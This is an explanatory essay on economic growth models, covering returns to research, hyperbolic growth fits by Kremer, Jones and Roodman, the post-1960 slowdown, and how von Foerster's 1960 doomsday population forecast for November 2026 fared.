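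When φ is below 1, a higher level of technology slows its own growth, and research input has to keep rising to make up for it. The growth rate stays constant if I^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which requires

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of I, where r = λ/(1−φ)

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which a lasting 1% increase in research input eventually raises technology.

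If λ = 1 and φ = −1, r is 0.5, and 2% annual growth in the number of researchers sustains 1% annual growth in technology. If the number of researchers now doubles and then continues to grow by 2% a year, technology grows by 2% at first. After 35 years, its growth has fallen to 1.33% and its level is 22% above the old path. Growth eventually returns to 1%, with technology 41% above the old path. In Romer's model, growth would instead keep rising for as long as the number of researchers did.

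Jones (1998), in *Growth*, says that in idea-based models generally, a change in population affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

### When ideas outweigh the fixed input

In a Malthusian economy like Kremer's, research input is determined within the model, because population rises in proportion to A^(1/ρ), where ρ is the share of the fixed input, mainly land. If a constant fraction of people look for ideas, research input rises in the same proportion.

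With land's share at a third, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 3% more people and 3% more research. If r is 0.5, the extra research eventually yields another 1.5% of technology, which is more than the original improvement, so growth accelerates. If r is 0.2, it yields only 0.6%, and growth slows as the economy gets larger. In general, a 1% improvement leads to a further r/ρ percent, and growth is hyperbolic when

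r > ρ

Kremer's general formula for the scale effect, B = λ − ρ·(1 − φ), gives the same condition, since it can be rewritten as B = λ·(1 − ρ/r). How fast growth accelerates therefore depends on λ as well as r. If r is 0.5 and ρ is a third, B is 0.33 when λ is 1 and 0.08 when λ is 0.25. An economy growing at 3% would be about 100 years from its singularity date in the first case and 400 in the second.

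The non-rivalry of ideas guarantees increasing returns when people, land and ideas all double, but land does not double, so non-rivalry alone is not enough to satisfy the condition. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, published in a journal in 2001), Jones therefore makes the stronger assumption that technical progress can outpace the diminishing returns from a fixed supply of land. His condition includes an extra parameter, σ, which is the percentage increase in productivity from a 1% increase in the stock of ideas. If A is measured in units of productivity, σ is 1 and his condition is r > ρ.

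The same condition matters for AI because the number of AI workers could grow with output, as the human population once did, though the fixed inputs would be different.

### When population does not follow output

Once births stop rising with output, the feedback is broken. Let population grow at a rate n that the economy does not affect, and let a constant fraction of people do research. Research input then grows at n and technology at r·n. With land included, Jones's model gives

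long-run growth of income per person = (r − ρ)·n

In a modern economy where land's share is small, this is close to r·n. Investment in machines makes it somewhat larger, or 1.5·r·n if capital's share is a third. With r at 0.5 and population growing by 1% a year, technology improves by 0.5% a year.

If n falls to zero, long-run growth also falls to zero. Technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. If the number of researchers is fixed, φ = −1, and growth starts at 1% a year, technology takes 150 years to double and another 600 to double again.

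Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. This is awkward for the theory, because if income growth had depended on population alone, it should have fallen by about three-quarters.

The usual defence of semi-endogenous models is that the fraction of people doing research rose. A tripling between 1950 and 1993 adds about 2.6 percentage points to the annual growth rate of research input, more than population growth does. But the fraction cannot rise forever, and when it levels off, research input will grow only at the population growth rate, n. On this account, the steady 2% growth of the past century was partly temporary.

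A rival family of models, often called Schumpeterian, avoids this conclusion. In these models a larger economy has more products to improve and spreads its researchers among them, so growth depends on research per product. A constant fraction of people in research can then sustain growth even if the population does not grow. The two theories are hard to tell apart in twentieth-century data because population, products and research all grew together.

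### A simulation from 25,000 BCE

Jones's 1999 paper uses the idea production function in a simulation that starts in 25,000 BCE. People divide their time between work and raising children. When wages are low, a raise leads people to have more children because subsistence is easier to afford, but once wages are high, it leads them to have fewer because time away from work means giving up more income. Mortality falls as consumption rises.

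The model also includes the fraction of output that goes to inventors, which Jones takes as given and uses to represent property rights. Workers move to whichever job pays better, so this fraction also equals the fraction of workers who look for ideas.

In the simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. Jones divides the increase into three factors that multiply together:

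| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 |
| Past discoveries making new ones easier | 4 |
| Larger fraction of resources going to inventors | 245 |

In Jones's simulation, the industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later without the twentieth-century improvement in property rights. Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution was inevitable for a range of parameter values, but that it could have come at a different time.

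The factor of 245 is weaker evidence for property rights than it looks. Jones needed changes in the inventors' share and temporary falls in productivity to make the model match the population data exactly. The share therefore also reflects anything else that raised invention, such as printing or the scientific method, and any errors in the population estimates.

### Estimates from chips, crops and the US economy

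For recent decades, economists can measure research input directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this for a range of products, industries and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided research spending by researchers' wages to estimate the effective number of researchers, then divided the growth rate of output or productivity by that number. They call this ratio research productivity. It should be constant if Romer's model is right, but they found that it was falling sharply in almost every case they studied.

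A well-known case of falling research productivity is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* puts this decline in research productivity at 6.8% a year. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, yields have risen by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while research productivity has fallen by 4% to 6% a year. The results for medicine were more mixed.

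Calculating r requires the growth rate of output as well as the rate at which research productivity falls. If output grows at a steady rate, research input must grow as fast as research productivity falls, and r is the growth rate of output divided by that of research input. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, their name for 1 − φ, is about 3.1, assuming that λ is 1.

| | Growth of output per year | Growth of research per year | r |
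|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | about 5 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4% to 6% | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| US total factor productivity | | 3.1 times as fast as productivity | 0.32 |

Chips have by far the highest returns to research, even though they are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip research rose 18-fold over a little more than 40 years, while chip density doubled about 21 times, an increase of around two-million-fold. Research would have to rise almost ninefold to double the productivity of the whole economy.

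The aggregate estimate of 0.32 narrowly fails the condition for a Malthusian economy if land's share is a third, but meets it if the share is a quarter. However, the estimate comes from an industrial economy with laboratories and research budgets, so it may not apply to farmers experimenting with new tools.

Some other evidence supports the results for agriculture. An essay in an OECD collection cites a review of broader measures of US farm technology, which also show a slowdown. Changes in climate or pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

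### Measuring research input

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for estimating r and the problems with the data. The estimate can change severalfold depending on which researchers are counted. For a chess program, the count could include only the people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. New specialities start small, so a narrow count usually grows faster. If the number of specialists increases tenfold while the wider field doubles and the software becomes four times as efficient, r is 0.6 by the narrow count and 2 by the broad one.

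Many advances also depend on research in other fields. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, for which a long series exists. But better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and they could not construct a matching series for research. They left out other cases for the same reason, so their sample favours technologies whose research is easy to identify.

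Spending is also an imperfect measure. In a large field, more money may bid up salaries, and dividing by wages corrects only part of this. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that additional researchers may be less productive than existing ones. If the people best suited to research enter first, average productivity falls as the profession expands, even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu expect this decline to be temporary, so treating it as a low φ would underestimate long-run growth.

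### Separating λ from φ

Even perfect data may not be enough to estimate both exponents. When research and technology grow at steady rates, only r can be estimated. For example, if research grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%, r is 0.25. All three rows below fit this history equally well, but they give different results if research input suddenly doubles.

| λ | φ | Growth just after research doubles | Years to reach half the eventual gain | B if ρ is 0.1 |
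|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2.0% | 13 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.4% | 31 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.2% | 65 | 0.15 |

Technology ends up 19% higher in every row. To tell the rows apart, a researcher needs data from periods when research input changed abruptly, but national research budgets rarely change that way.

Published estimates of the two exponents vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies with λ between 0.10 and 0.85 and φ between 0.02 and 1.44. A φ above 1 would make growth hyperbolic even with a constant number of researchers. Estimates also vary within a single study of the United States and Germany, from 0.10 to 0.48 for λ and from 0.1 to 0.83 for φ. Depending on how that study's values are paired, r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.8.

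Erdil and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which suggest that returns diminish fairly strongly as researchers are added at any one time, but only weakly as the stock of ideas grows. λ would then be well below 1 and φ only somewhat below 1, far from the λ of 1 and φ of −2.1 behind the aggregate US figure.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of output by the growth of research, but this works only if both have been growing steadily for long enough. Linear regression can estimate λ and φ separately but relies on an approximation. Erdil and colleagues propose treating technology as a random process, much as Roodman does for world output, and fitting it by maximum likelihood. When data are scarce, they recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior judgement about plausible values.

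Better statistical methods help only to a limited extent. The survey reports that often no measure of research improves the fit significantly over setting λ to zero, which means ignoring research altogether. This makes it hard to choose a measure by how well it explains progress. Few people believe that research has no effect on technology, so it is more likely that the data series are too short, smooth and noisy to show the effect. If so, a Bayesian estimate of r will depend heavily on the prior.

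### Whether TFP measures ideas

Economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP) as a residual, so its growth depends on how they measure the other inputs. If they attribute more growth to education, less remains for ideas and the estimate of r falls. TFP also rises when workers and machines move to better-run firms, even without any new technology. In an economy where such moves were common, TFP growth would overstate the growth of ideas.

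Regulation or weaker competition could have the opposite effect, holding back productivity while invention continued. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, think the US data fit this pattern better. They linked patents to US Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021 to study the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth.

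In their data, R&D input tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues also found. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose from 1977 to 2017, although they fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies often used. Counts of heavily cited and "breakthrough" patents rose in both groups. A 1% increase in a firm's R&D was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link did not weaken.

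The part of growth not explained by firms' own patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. This would still be a problem for growth models, because those spillovers are the reason non-rivalry matters.

The paper acknowledges that its estimates are not causal and that patents cover only some ideas. Patenting practice has also changed. The paper allows for changes that affect all firms equally, but a shift in what particular firms choose to patent could still raise the estimates.

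The finding is also less damaging to semi-endogenous theory than the title suggests, because the theory does not require ideas per researcher to fall. If φ is between 0 and 1, ideas per researcher can rise while percentage growth per researcher declines. Suppose that φ is 0.5 when ideas are counted as patents, and that 1% more ideas raises TFP by only 0.16%. Measured in TFP, 1 − φ is then 0.5/0.16, or about 3.1, the value that Bloom and colleagues estimated. So patents per researcher could rise even if r is low.

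Fort and colleagues have a stronger objection to how β is estimated. The equation treats β as a constant, and an analyst can always choose a value that fits the gap between research and growth, but the estimates differ by sector and period. An r estimated from the past 80 years may therefore not hold for the next 80.

### Roughly constant returns over twelve thousand years

Roodman's fit to world output since 10,000 BCE seems to contradict the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. His preferred research elasticity of 0.20, which is equivalent to φ when λ is 1, is close enough to zero to suggest roughly constant returns. It implies an r of about 1.25, four times the aggregate US figure.

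Part of the conflict is about definitions. At φ = 0, a team that adds one unit of technology a year raises the level of technology by 1% when it is 100 and by 0.5% when it is 200. The team is as productive as before in Roodman's sense, but half as productive by the measure that Bloom and colleagues use, which declines whenever φ is below 1.

Roodman notes that growth can also accelerate when returns to research are falling, provided that the other inputs grow with output. His conversion formula leaves out fixed inputs, and when ρ is zero, any positive r is enough for hyperbolic growth. With the US estimate of φ, −2.1, the formula gives a B of about 0.2. With feedback this weak, an economy growing at 3% would still reach a singularity, but in about 170 years, compared with 61 years at his preferred B of 0.55.

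The remaining gap between 0.20 and −2.1 is too large to be explained by differences in definition. Returns to research may have fallen in the last century after staying roughly constant for thousands of years. Counting only formal R&D would also make modern returns look too low, because formal research grew from almost nothing and partly replaced uncounted research by mechanics and farmers.

Another reason Roodman's estimate could be too high is that his equation contains only total output, which implicitly keeps the fraction of output spent on research constant. If that fraction rose as much as it does in Jones's simulation, fitting the equation attributes the resulting acceleration to the size of the economy, which raises both B and the apparent returns to research. The fraction of people looking for ideas has an upper limit, unlike the size of the economy.

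## Why growth stopped accelerating after 1960

Between 1960 and 2019, world output grew almost ninefold. In Roodman's preferred equation, which has a scale effect of 0.55, an economy that much larger grows more than three times as fast. Growth instead fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s.

### How far growth fell below the curve

The table gives average yearly growth in Roodman's data. The last column is the growth rate that his equation produces from the level of output at the start of each period.

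| Period | Population | Income per person | GWP | GWP on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Population growth held at 2.0% to 2.1% a year from 1962 to 1973, then slowed to 1.1% by 2019. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Output growth has stayed in the same range since his data end, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026.

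Roodman's stricter test, which compares growth at each date with the prediction of a model fitted only to earlier data, also shows a shortfall since 1960. Growth during the first century of the industrial revolution was faster than predicted.

The decade averages suggest that the shortfall began later than that. Growth was far above the final fitted curve in the 1950s and 1960s and dropped below it only in the 1980s, so the slowdown started from an unusually high rate. Roodman's test re-estimates the parameters with each new fit, so its results need not agree with this comparison for every decade.

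Fast growth in the early decades also made up for slow growth later. Starting from output in 1960, the curve reaches about $75 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, and actual output was $73.6 trillion. This match is not evidence for the curve, because Roodman fitted it to these same data. By 2019, actual growth was below the curve's, but output was still close to it. The difference in output would grow quickly after that. From 2019 the curve rises to about $130 trillion by 2026, while growth of 3% a year gives $91 trillion.

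Population fell much further below its curve. A curve with von Foerster's doomsday date of November 2026, a scale effect of 1 and the 1960 population of 3.0 billion gives 4.4 billion people in 1980, matching the actual population. For 2019 it gives 27 billion, but the actual population was 7.6 billion.

### Births stopped following output

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay by Scott Alexander based on a conversation with Paul Christiano, connects the two departures. Extra output used to support a larger population, but industrial economies put much of it into machines instead. A tractor can replace farm workers but can't invent anything, so the economy kept growing without a matching increase in the number of possible inventors.

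If all the growth since 1960 had gone into supporting more people at the 1960 income of $2,764, rather than partly into raising incomes, the world would have had about 27 billion people in 2019. Von Foerster's curve happens to give about the same population for that year.

The two versions of this explanation differ on why population stopped keeping up. Christiano suggests that technology began to improve faster than people could reproduce, starting in England and Holland around 1650. In his fuller model, Kremer instead assumed a demographic transition, in which richer parents choose to have fewer children.

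World population growth slowed with the demographic transition, before it reached a biological limit. Such a limit would eventually have ended hyperbolic growth. On von Foerster's curve, growth passes 4% a year around 2002, and it would soon have required more births than women can have. Actual growth never got much above 2% a year, and it fell while births per woman were halving. The limit may have mattered in particular countries.

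Growth seems to have stopped accelerating in Britain before it did worldwide, which fits the demographic explanation. Alexander thinks Britain left its hyperbolic path around 1900 and the world around 1960, and births also fell in Britain decades before they fell worldwide. This is only weak support, because ideas cross borders. Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that nobody thinks growth in Kenya, Japan or France depends mainly on each country's own population growth.

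Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that falling birth rates stopped growth from accelerating. Output growth fell by about two percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, and slower population growth accounts for only 0.2 points of that. The rest was slower growth in income per person. Fewer births could hardly have caused that by reducing the number of inventors, since people born in 1970 would not have started working in research until the 1990s.

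The end of postwar catch-up is a more likely cause. Countries that are behind can grow quickly by adopting existing technology, and they slow down as they approach the leaders. Roodman mentions Japan as an example. In his data for France, growth in income per person fell from 4.4% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s.

Falling births better explain why growth did not keep rising to 6% or 7%. They also matter more over the longer period, since slower population growth accounts for a little over half of the fall in output growth between the 1960s and the 2010s.

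Alexander makes some stronger claims that the data don't support. He dates the end of hyperbolic population growth to 1961, about two decades too early by the figures above. He also says that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or medieval Burgundy could have projected the trend to reach infinity in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two. But with a scale effect of 0.55, growth in the two centuries before the year 1 points to a singularity around the year 3000, and growth in the eleventh century points to one around 1630. Such errors are hard to see on his graph because it counts back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale.

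A second graph in the Slate Star Codex essay shows income per person also doubling faster and faster until 1960. Alexander calls the graph sketchy because he had to leave out all periods when income fell.

### Ideas became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues' evidence suggests another explanation: each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. On its own, this does not explain why acceleration stopped when it did, because in their US figures research effort was already rising much faster than productivity growth before 1960, while world output growth was still accelerating.

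The fact that ideas are getting harder to find may also not be enough to stop growth from accelerating. Growth accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed the share of fixed inputs in production, ρ. Roodman's illustrative production function gives capital, people and skills a share of 0.3 each and natural resources 0.1. If only natural resources are fixed, ρ is 0.1, and r would have to be below that to prevent acceleration. Two US estimates of r are well above 0.1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to 0.32, and Roodman got 0.25 when he recalculated it using research spending adjusted for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages.

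Once births no longer depend on output, population counts as a fixed input here, even if it grows for other reasons. This raises ρ to 0.4. Skills may also be a fixed input, since people can spend only so many years in school. Counting them as fixed raises ρ to 0.7. The table applies the condition to two values of r, Roodman's recalculated US figure and the 1.25 implied by his preferred fit to the past twelve thousand years.

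| Inputs that grow with output | ρ | If r is 0.25 | If r is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, people and skills | 0.1 | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| Capital and skills | 0.4 | Does not | Accelerates |
| Capital only | 0.7 | Does not | Accelerates |

With these shares, growth would have kept accelerating on capital alone if research still returned as much as the long-run fit implies. It would also have accelerated, even with the low returns of recent decades, if births still followed output. The shares are round numbers and both estimates of r are uncertain, so this does not prove that both changes were needed to end the acceleration. It does show that "ideas are getting harder to find" and "people are having fewer children" can both be part of the explanation.

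### What kept growth per person steady

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1950, close to its rate over the previous seventy years. Growth should have slowed in the leading economies if the feedback broke and research became less productive. Jones explains the steady US rate with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources.

| Source of US growth in income per person since 1950 | Percentage points a year |
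|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of workers and other inputs | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The education figure comes from years of schooling, which rose from 4 in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, just under one year per decade. Each extra year raises a worker's earnings by 5% to 7%, so a year per decade adds about 0.5% a year. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs.

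The allocation figure is a rough guess that draws on a study which estimated how much the economy gained when falling discrimination let women and Black Americans enter jobs that suited their talents. Jones notes that another study found that allocation in US manufacturing had worsened, although measurement error may explain most of that result.

Subtracting these three sources leaves 1 percentage point for new ideas. Jones assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raises income per person by a third of 1%. The labour force grew by about 1% a year, which contributes 0.33 points. To supply the remaining 0.67 points, the share of people in research must have grown by 2% a year.

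The split therefore depends on the assumed value of one-third. If it were one-half, population growth and the rising research share would contribute 0.5 points each. An independent estimate is 0.28, fairly close to Jones's assumption. The share of US workers doing research and development grew by about 2.6% a year between 1950 and 1993, and the labour force grew by 1% a year, so the number of researchers grew by 3.6% a year, compared with 1% growth from ideas. But official counts miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company, and it is unclear how much research in Germany, Japan or China to include.

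Population growth is the only source of economic growth that can continue indefinitely. The share of people who work or do research cannot exceed 100%, the allocation of resources cannot improve beyond the optimum, and people cannot spend more than a lifetime in school. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) therefore calls the growth from education and rising research investment "inherently temporary". Some of these limits are already having an effect. The proportions of young Americans who finish high school and college levelled off in the 1990s, at about 85% and 33%.

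Once the temporary sources of growth run out, population growth of 1% a year would support income growth of only about 0.3% a year. How quickly growth would slow depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Jones considers a case where technology initially grows at 2% a year, its long-run growth rate is 1%, and the share of people in research no longer rises. Growth gets halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years using the aggregate US estimate of research productivity, and in 203 years using the estimate for computer chips.

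According to Jones, the United States kept growing at 2% a year by moving a rising share of its people into schools, jobs and laboratories. Its steady growth is therefore poor evidence that the economy has a natural rate of 2%.

### A constant rate or a temporary pause

In Hanson's account, growth comes from a series of modes, each with its own constant rate, rather than from one accelerating process. Growth stopped accelerating because the world has mostly finished switching from farming to industry. This fits the levelling-off, but his two versions give different rates for industry. In the sum of four exponentials, industry doubles output every 15 years, or about 4.7% a year. Removing his adjustment for new goods lowers that to about 4%, reasonably close to the record since 1970. In the version he prefers, industry grows at 11% a year, so total growth should have been rising throughout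 the past sixty years.

Hanson's modes describe total output, so the steadiest series, US output per person, is the wrong one for this explanation. Output per person has grown at a constant rate, but US population growth has fallen by about three-quarters since the 1820s, so total US output cannot have grown at a constant rate. World output growth has also varied, from 5.0% in the 1960s to 3.1% in the 1980s and 3.9% in the 2000s.

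Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is "a temporary, century-scale deviation", after which acceleration could resume. Increasing returns easily explain why growth accelerated over thousands of years, but he knows of no equally simple theory of why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries. He adds that steady growth could equally be the start of a slower-than-exponential path. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in growth, because growth has changed so much over history.

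Long pauses have happened before. In Roodman's series, world output was the same in 500 as in 200 and slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, but growth later resumed at a higher rate. Those intervals of 300 and 200 years are much longer than the sixty years since 1960.

In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so doublings of output are a better measure of the test period than years. World output doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019, but only a little over twice between the year 1 and 1700. Three doublings without acceleration are a serious failure for the model, even though they took only a lifetime. The earlier pauses also happened in a Malthusian economy, where population could recover after a plague or famine and restart the feedback. No comparable recovery is happening now, since births are still low in countries that have been rich for generations.

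### What people could have known in 1960

The demographic explanation rests on facts that were available before 1960, which makes it more convincing than one invented to rescue a failed model. Births in England had been falling since the 1870s while incomes rose, so von Foerster and his colleagues could have known that richer people do not always have larger families. Alexander says von Foerster understood that his equation was not literally true, and that the exact date was mostly a joke.

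Models that reproduce the slowdown were developed after it began. According to Roodman's survey, population growth in Lee's 1988 model slows as technology advances, which can account for the fall in fertility since the 1950s. Kremer's version followed in 1993, and Galor and Weil's was published in 2000. The slowdown was already apparent by then, so the models' ability to reproduce it is only weak evidence for them. They do have one advantage over an ad hoc explanation, because fertility can be measured independently of output, and it fell by half.

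Roodman's one-variable equation leaves out the demographic transition. When he fits it to world population, the median singularity date moves to 2175, and he presumes this is because the model did not predict the fall in fertility. His larger model with several inputs includes a shift from having more children to educating them better, but he chose the strength of the effect arbitrarily. The simulated economy still explodes because population continues to respond to output.

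The explanations also lead to different predictions. In Roodman's source, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100 even under the high UN projection. If industry is a growth mode with its own constant rate, that fall should not affect output growth until a new mode begins. If the slowdown is a pause, growth should return to the curve even though births stay low.

The demographic explanation, combined with low returns to research, predicts that growth per person will gradually fall as the shares of people in education and research stop rising. It also predicts that growth could accelerate again if money could be turned into researchers, as it once was, which is why Alexander ends his essay with AI. A sustained acceleration while births stayed low and there was no new supply of researchers would be strong evidence against this explanation.

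## Forecasts that named a date, and how they fared

Some researchers who fitted a hyperbola to historical data also published the date at which it reaches infinity. Two of these dates had passed by mid-November 2026, with world population growing by about 1% a year and output by about 3%. The better-known date came from von Foerster and his colleagues, whose forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years.

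### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. They then fitted the curve

population = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, t₀ is the singularity date, and K and k are constants. Their least-squares estimates were 2026.87 for t₀ (± 5.50 years), 1.79 × 10^11 for K and 0.990 for k (± 0.009). The scale effect, B, is 1/k, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

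Von Foerster and his two colleagues worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and drew on game theory. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and so form coalitions, until humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. In their view, a larger coalition plays better, so growth speeds up as the population rises.

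The paper is half a joke. It calls people "elements" and t₀ "doomsday", and it runs the formula backwards to find that a lone Adam lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It is optimistic about food, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations and could probably do so for three more. It predicts that people will instead run out of room and "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, it proposes a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding families to just over two children. It also mentions emigration into space, but says that, regrettably, the emigrants could not be allowed to return.

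The day was also part of the joke, since 13 November 2026 was a Friday and would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that an error of five and a half years either way gives no support for a particular day. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the date first and fitted the rest of the curve around it, and the coincidence makes that more plausible. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for birth control.

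But the paper does make serious claims about how well the evidence supports the date, including that reaching doomsday meant extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true in years but not in doublings, because the formula has population double fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, then more than three times by 2020 and infinitely many times by the end of 2026.

Another claim is that the curve fits two thousand years of data, with a typical error of 7%. That fit depended on the population estimates then in print. The formula gives 95 million people in the year 1, while Kremer's estimate is 170 million and HYDE's is 232 million. For 1500 it gives 362 million, compared with Kremer's 425 million and HYDE's 503 million. It isn't close until 1700, when it gives 580 million, compared with 610 million and 592 million. So on these later estimates, most of the good fit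 comes from about three centuries.

The stated error of ± 5.5 years also assumes that the formula has the right shape. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the constants and notes that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also looks reasonable on the graph. That curve puts population growth in 1960 at only 0.8% a year, less than half the actual rate, but the error is hard to see on a graph covering two millennia.

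### Thirty good years

Demographers attacked the paper quickly. *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, and the authors replied in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is a statement of what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast includes the claim that the trend will continue. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, since it says the population will become infinite only if the growth pattern of the past two thousand years continues.

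The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the prediction would prove unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*. But in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the paper to a Canadian parliamentary committee as evidence of the need for pesticides.

Dorn was wrong about the timing. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates and with a constant-growth forecast, in which population grows from its 1960 level at 1.9% a year, its average rate in the 1950s.

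| Year | Doomsday formula (billions) | Steady 1.9% growth (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.3 | 7.8 |

Actual population was 14% above the formula's prediction in 1975 and still 6% above it in 1990. The historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to falter around 1993. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. Population was 11% below the prediction by 2000 and 71% below it by 2020.

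*Science* published two checks on the forecast, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. Population was indeed ahead of schedule in 1987, at about 5 billion people compared with the 4.7 billion given by the formula.

The growth rate fell below the formula's well before total population did. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, while the formula implied 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were 1.9%. In the 1980s actual growth slowed to 1.7% while the formula's rose to 2.4%, and in the 1990s the two rates were 1.4% and 3.2%. By the mid-1970s population was so far ahead of the formula that it took about twenty years of slower growth to lose the lead. The formula is a hyperbola, which specifies how the growth rate changes, so comparing totals was a slow way to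 test it.

The steady forecast in the table is another reason not to make much of the doomsday formula's early success. The steady forecast was closer to the truth at every date, although it contained no theory of acceleration. (The 1.9% comes from later data, so a forecaster in 1960 might have chosen a slightly different rate.) Until about 1990, the formula did roughly as well as any sensible extrapolation would have. The two forecasts differ greatly only after 2000, and by then the acceleration had been over for decades.

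Willms added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model. He replaced it with curves that level off and have five free parameters. The extra parameters let these curves fit both the acceleration and the slowdown, but choosing a more flexible curve after the slowdown is much easier than predicting it.

### What people wrote when the date arrived

The formula gives 63 billion people at the start of 2024. The actual population that year was 8.2 billion, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The forecast is already too high by a factor of more than seven, so it has failed even though the 1960 paper's error range runs for another six years, until 2032.

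Most commentators in 2026 attributed the forecast's failure to lower-than-expected births. Cohen said von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. He was more generous in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), saying that von Foerster got the picture right just as it was changing.

The 1960 paper calculated that halving the birth rate would stop population growth. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, without the population-control mechanism that the paper called a "peoplo-stat". The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen, a problem the paper anticipated.

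The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the forecast in a 2026 article for *Science*, summarised in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He thinks the mathematics was sound and that von Foerster was right about the acceleration, but wrong to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. Social patterns, unlike physical laws, depend on circumstances.

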